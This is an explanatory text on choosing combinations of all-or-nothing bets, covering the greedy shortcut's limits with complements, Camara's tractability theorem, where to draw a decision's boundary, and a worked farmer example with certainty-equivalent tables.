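Fifty optional bets can form 2⁵⁰ different sets, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that evaluated a million sets a second would need about 36 years to check them all, and ten more bets would multiply that time by 1,024.

If a risk-averse investor can take any fraction of each bet, finding the best mix is much easier, because every small improvement leads towards it. But many decisions are all or nothing, and a common shortcut for these is to start with no bets and keep adding the one with the highest marginal contribution until none helps. This fails with complements. Neither the town's bridge nor its road is worth building first, so the method adds neither and misses the gain of 4 from building both. Checking every pair would find the bridge and the road, but it would miss three parts that cost 2 each and are worth 10 only when all three are in place. Fifty bets form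 19,600 triples, and some useful groups may be larger.

The shortcut works well when bets are substitutes. In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher showed that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of up to k bets. Their result assumes that adding a bet never lowers the total value, and that a bet's marginal contribution never increases as the set grows.

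To prove this, let V be the value of the best set of at most k bets and v the value reached so far. Adding all the bets in the best set would raise the total by at least V − v. Because contributions shrink as the set grows, those bets' separate contributions must add up to at least V − v, so one of them must add at least (V − v)/k. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏV, which is less than V/e, or about 37% of V.

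The shortcut usually does better than this. Suppose a charity can fund two of three programmes. The first reaches villages 1, 2 and 3, the second reaches villages 4, 5 and 6, and the third reaches villages 2, 3, 4 and 5. The shortcut picks the third programme first because it reaches the most villages. Adding either of the others brings the total to five villages, while the first and second together would have reached all six.

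The guarantee no longer applies once costs are subtracted and an extra bet can lower the total, as the fifth vaccine team did. It also does not help when every bet is unfavourable on its own. If a bet's contribution never grows as others are added, a set is worth at most the sum of its members' separate values, so a set of unfavourable bets is worth less than nothing. A worthwhile set of unfavourable bets must therefore include some that raise each other's contributions, and the shortcut can miss these.

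### Camara's theorem

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, shows that no quick method can always find the best set, assuming that P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some puzzles have no fast general solution method, even though anyone can check an answer quickly. In a 2018 poll, 88% of theoretical computer scientists said they believed it.

In Camara's model, a person faces n decisions with k options each. The list of options has only nk entries, but the person can combine them in kⁿ ways. Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list. Camara proves that if someone chooses tractably, always maximises expected utility, and doesn't care which decision a result comes from, they must behave as if they were judging each decision separately. If they care only about their total income, they must also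 be indifferent to risk.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of bets. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter to satisfy as many conditions as possible. For each letter, the person chooses between a "true" bet and a "false" bet. Someone then draws a condition at random, and each chosen bet that satisfies it pays a prize. If one prize is as good as several, the best bets are those with the highest chance of at least one prize. That chance equals the share of conditions satisfied, so anyone who could always find the best bets quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly. Camara extends the argument to every utility function that ignores the order of the decisions, except those that add up a separate value for each result.

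Judging each decision separately can lead to a worse outcome. In one of Camara's examples, a person chooses whether to win a fruit on heads or on tails, then chooses again for a second fruit on the same toss. They can eat only one fruit before the other spoils. Betting on opposite sides guarantees them a fruit. But each side looks equally good when judged alone, so they may bet on heads both times and get nothing half the time.

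The theorem applies to methods that must work for every list of decisions, however long. Someone with four bets can still compare all sixteen sets. The theorem also does not directly explain why Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the worse pair, since they had only four combinations to consider. They may, however, have been following a habit that saves effort in larger problems.

Camara's later essay, *Tractable Choice*, considers a method that solves 99% of problems within a minute and settles for a worse choice in the rest. The method may be sensible, but it does not maximise expected utility, which requires the best choice every time. For many goals, some fast methods guarantee at least half of the best possible payoff, but no utility function can account for all their choices. Fast methods whose choices do fit a utility function cannot guarantee any fraction of the best payoff. This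 is a good reason to settle for a set of bets that is clearly better than the alternatives one has checked.

Some large problems also split into small ones. Camara imagines a consumer choosing a place to live, sunscreen and a winter coat. The value of the coat and the sunscreen depends on the place, but neither affects the value of the other. The consumer can therefore work out what to buy in each place and then choose the place. With three cities and ten yes-or-no purchases of this kind, this means evaluating 60 options instead of 3,072 combinations.

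### Where the set ends

Even a perfect search covers only the bets that someone has listed. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), contrasting the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who fully followed the first would have to choose one plan for their whole life, and Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People have to work with a "small world" that leaves most things out.

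In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. How much Jones enjoys the convertible may depend on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, so the three options may not have the certain results they seem to have. Savage had no rule for choosing the boundary of a decision problem and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience.

The verdict on a bet can reverse more than once as more of a person's other risks are counted. Suppose Nadia has log utility and savings of 100, and works for an airline. She can buy shares in an oil company that will gain 30 if the oil price rises and lose 32 if it falls, and the two are equally likely. If the price rises, the airline will lay her off for a year and she will lose her wages of 60. Her husband works for a drilling firm, and he will earn 60 next year only if the price rises. Nadia should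 reject the shares if she counts only her savings, buy them if she also counts her own wages, and reject them if she counts her husband's wages too.

| What Nadia counts | Certainty equivalent without the shares | With the shares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her savings | 100.0 | 94.0 | Refuse |
| Her savings and her wages next year | 126.5 | 129.0 | Buy |
| Also nine later years of secure wages | 669.3 | 669.0 | Refuse |
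| Her savings and both their wages next year | 160.0 | 155.9 | Refuse |

The shares protect Nadia against losing a year's wages. That protection is worth its expected cost of 1 if she would have only her savings to live on, but not if she can borrow against many years of secure wages or if her husband's job already protects the household.

Widening the boundary can make the answer worse. If Nadia and her husband share their money, counting her job but not his gives the wrong answer, while counting neither happens to give the right one. The items that matter most are large compared with the bet and depend on the same event, so Nadia should ask what else in her life depends on the oil price before she considers the rest of her finances.

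Future offers can also matter. A project that gains 8 looks worth funding if the money would otherwise sit idle. But if there is a 60% chance that a project gaining 15 will come along next month and need the same money, waiting gains 9 on average.

Nobody will foresee some of the events that affect the bets. Zeckhauser (2010), in *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, distinguishes risk, where investors know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know only what might happen, and ignorance, where they do not know even that. He gives the example of the economist David Ricardo, who made a good bet on poor information when he bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo. Ricardo could not calculate Napoleon's chances, but he knew that the seller was eager, that few others were bidding, and that he would gain much more from a British victory than he would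 lose from a defeat. Zeckhauser argues that such investments are often very profitable because most investors avoid them. However, his examples are mostly people who succeeded, and he accepts that some large losses are inevitable.

### Excusing bad bets

Zeckhauser also says that if none of your investments looks foolish afterwards, you are avoiding the unknowable too much, just as an engineer whose bridges never fall may be building them too strong. This may be good advice, but people can also use it to excuse investments that were foolish. Almost any losing bet can be defended as a hedge, as diversification or as one of the failures that a bold strategy must expect.

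Such excuses take many results to expose. Suppose a funder says that each of its grants has a 10% chance of a great success. Even if that is true, there is about a 12% chance that twenty grants will all fail. If the real chance of success is 5%, that rises to about 36%. Twenty failures are only about three times as likely at the lower success rate, which is weak evidence against a funder with a plausible explanation.

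Sellers can use the same excuses. According to the FCIC, the fund manager Kyle Bass told Congress that banks had designed securities from low-rated mortgage tranches "to make dangerous, lowly rated tranches of subprime debt deceptively attractive". The buyers thought diversification had made the securities safe.

The best protection is to make the claim specific before anyone knows the result. Someone who calls a bet a hedge should be able to say when it pays and what else they own that loses money then. If the reason is diversification, the bet must make money on average. A bet justified as a step to a better one should get no extra credit until someone names the better bet and says how likely it is to come up.

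### A procedure and an example

A short procedure can catch most of these problems:

1. List the situations that matter, with their probabilities, and write down what each bet pays in each one. Include whatever else the chooser owns that depends on the same situations, and any extra payoff from combining bets.
2. Calculate the value of the whole set, and the marginal contribution of each bet to it.
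3. Apply the drop test, removing bets that lower the total and recalculating each time. If there are few enough bets, compare every set.
4. Name the reason why the remaining set is worth more than its parts suggest.
5. Estimate the chance that the later steps will be carried out, and check whether the first step is still worth taking.
6. Find the largest possible loss, including losses from events that are missing from the list, and check that the chooser can bear it.

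Suppose a farmer with log utility will have 200 after a wet summer and 100 after a dry one, and the chance of a dry summer is 30%. The farmer has four offers.

- A borehole costs 12 and is useless without a pump.
- A pump costs 8 and is useless without the borehole. Together they would save crops worth 80 in a dry summer.
- Rainfall insurance costs 12 and pays 30 if the summer is dry, whatever happens to the crops.
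- A share in a neighbour's barley costs 20, and returns 26 after a wet summer or 2 after a dry one. The neighbour recommends it as diversification.

| Bet | Gain if wet (70%) | Gain if dry (30%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole alone | −12 | −12 | −12.0 |
| Pump alone | −8 | −8 | −8.0 |
| Insurance | −12 | +18 | −3.0 |
| Barley | +6 | −18 | −1.2 |
| Extra from having both borehole and pump | 0 | +80 | +24.0 |
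| All four | −26 | +60 | −0.2 |

Each bet has negative expected value, and so does the full set. But the set pays when the farmer is poor, so it may still be worth taking. The second and third steps require the certainty equivalents.

| Set | Wealth if wet | Wealth if dry | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | 162.5 |
| Insurance only | 188 | 118 | 163.5 |
| All four | 174 | 160 | 169.7 |
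| All but the borehole | 186 | 92 | 150.6 |
| All but the pump | 182 | 88 | 146.4 |
| All but the insurance | 186 | 142 | 171.5 |
| All but the barley | 168 | 178 | 170.9 |
| Borehole and pump | 180 | 160 | 173.8 |

All four bets together are worth 7.2 more than doing nothing, and someone selling the package could truthfully say so, but two of the bets make it worse. The marginal contributions are +19.1 for the borehole, +23.3 for the pump, −1.9 for the insurance and −1.3 for the barley. Dropping the insurance raises the value to 171.5, and dropping the barley as well raises it to 173.8. None of the sixteen possible sets is worth more.

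If the farmer had started with nothing and added one bet at a time, they would have bought the insurance and stopped at 163.5, because each half of the irrigation system loses money without the other.

The borehole and the pump are worth keeping because they are complements. The pair also gains 4 on average and pays in a dry summer, when the farmer most needs the money. The insurance is a real hedge and would be worth buying if the farmer had no irrigation, but with irrigation a drought costs too little to justify the price of the cover. The barley is a different crop, but it suffers from the same droughts. Even if its results were unrelated to the weather, it would lose money on average without protecting against anything.

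The 30% chance of a dry summer is only an estimate. Irrigating is better than doing nothing if the true chance is above about 18%, so a farmer who can say only that it lies between 20% and 40% can still go ahead.

The fifth step may matter more. A farmer who drills the borehole in autumn may not have the time or money to install the pump before summer. A borehole without a pump leaves them with 188 or 88, a certainty equivalent of 149.7. Drilling is better than buying the insurance only if the chance of installing the pump in time is above about 59%. If the insurer sells cover until spring, the farmer can wait and buy it only if the pump is not ready, which lowers the threshold to about 56%.

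Finally, the table leaves out the possibility that the borehole finds no water. The farmer would then have 80 after a dry summer. If the bank would take the farm at any wealth below 75, the farmer would keep it, but with the barley as well they would have 62 and lose it.
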